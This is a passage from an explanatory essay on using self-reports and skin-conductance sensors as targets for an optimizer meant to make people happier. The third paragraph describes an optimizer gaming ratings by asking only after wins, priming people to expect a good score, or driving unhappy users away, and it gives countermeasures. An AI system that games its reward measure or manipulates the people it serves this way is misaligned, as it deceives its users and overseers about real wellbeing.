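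Self-reports are also the only practical way to make some distinctions. Bose argues that no current wearable can distinguish equanimity from suppressed emotion, and that people's own accounts are essential for doing so.

An optimizer that rejects anything people rate below 0.5 and then maximizes the arousal signal will choose the haunted house, while one that maximizes the ratings themselves will choose the loved song. Either way, the sensor can still be useful for deciding when to ask people for ratings, since a sudden jump in skin conductance suggests that something has happened.

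Ratings are proxies too, and an optimizer can raise them without making anyone happier. It could ask for ratings only after wins, or lead people to expect a good score, as the false sleep reports did. It could also drive away unhappy users so that only satisfied ones are left to answer. Asking at random times prevents the first trick, and following up with people who have left makes the last less effective.

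Whenever we ask people how they feel, we still have to decide which moment should count. A slot machine player might rate a loss disguised as a win as pleasant when the lights flash, the evening as exciting when she gets home, and the evening as a mistake when she checks her bank balance the next morning. An optimizer trained on her first answer would give her more flashing lights, while one trained on her last might suggest that she stay at home.
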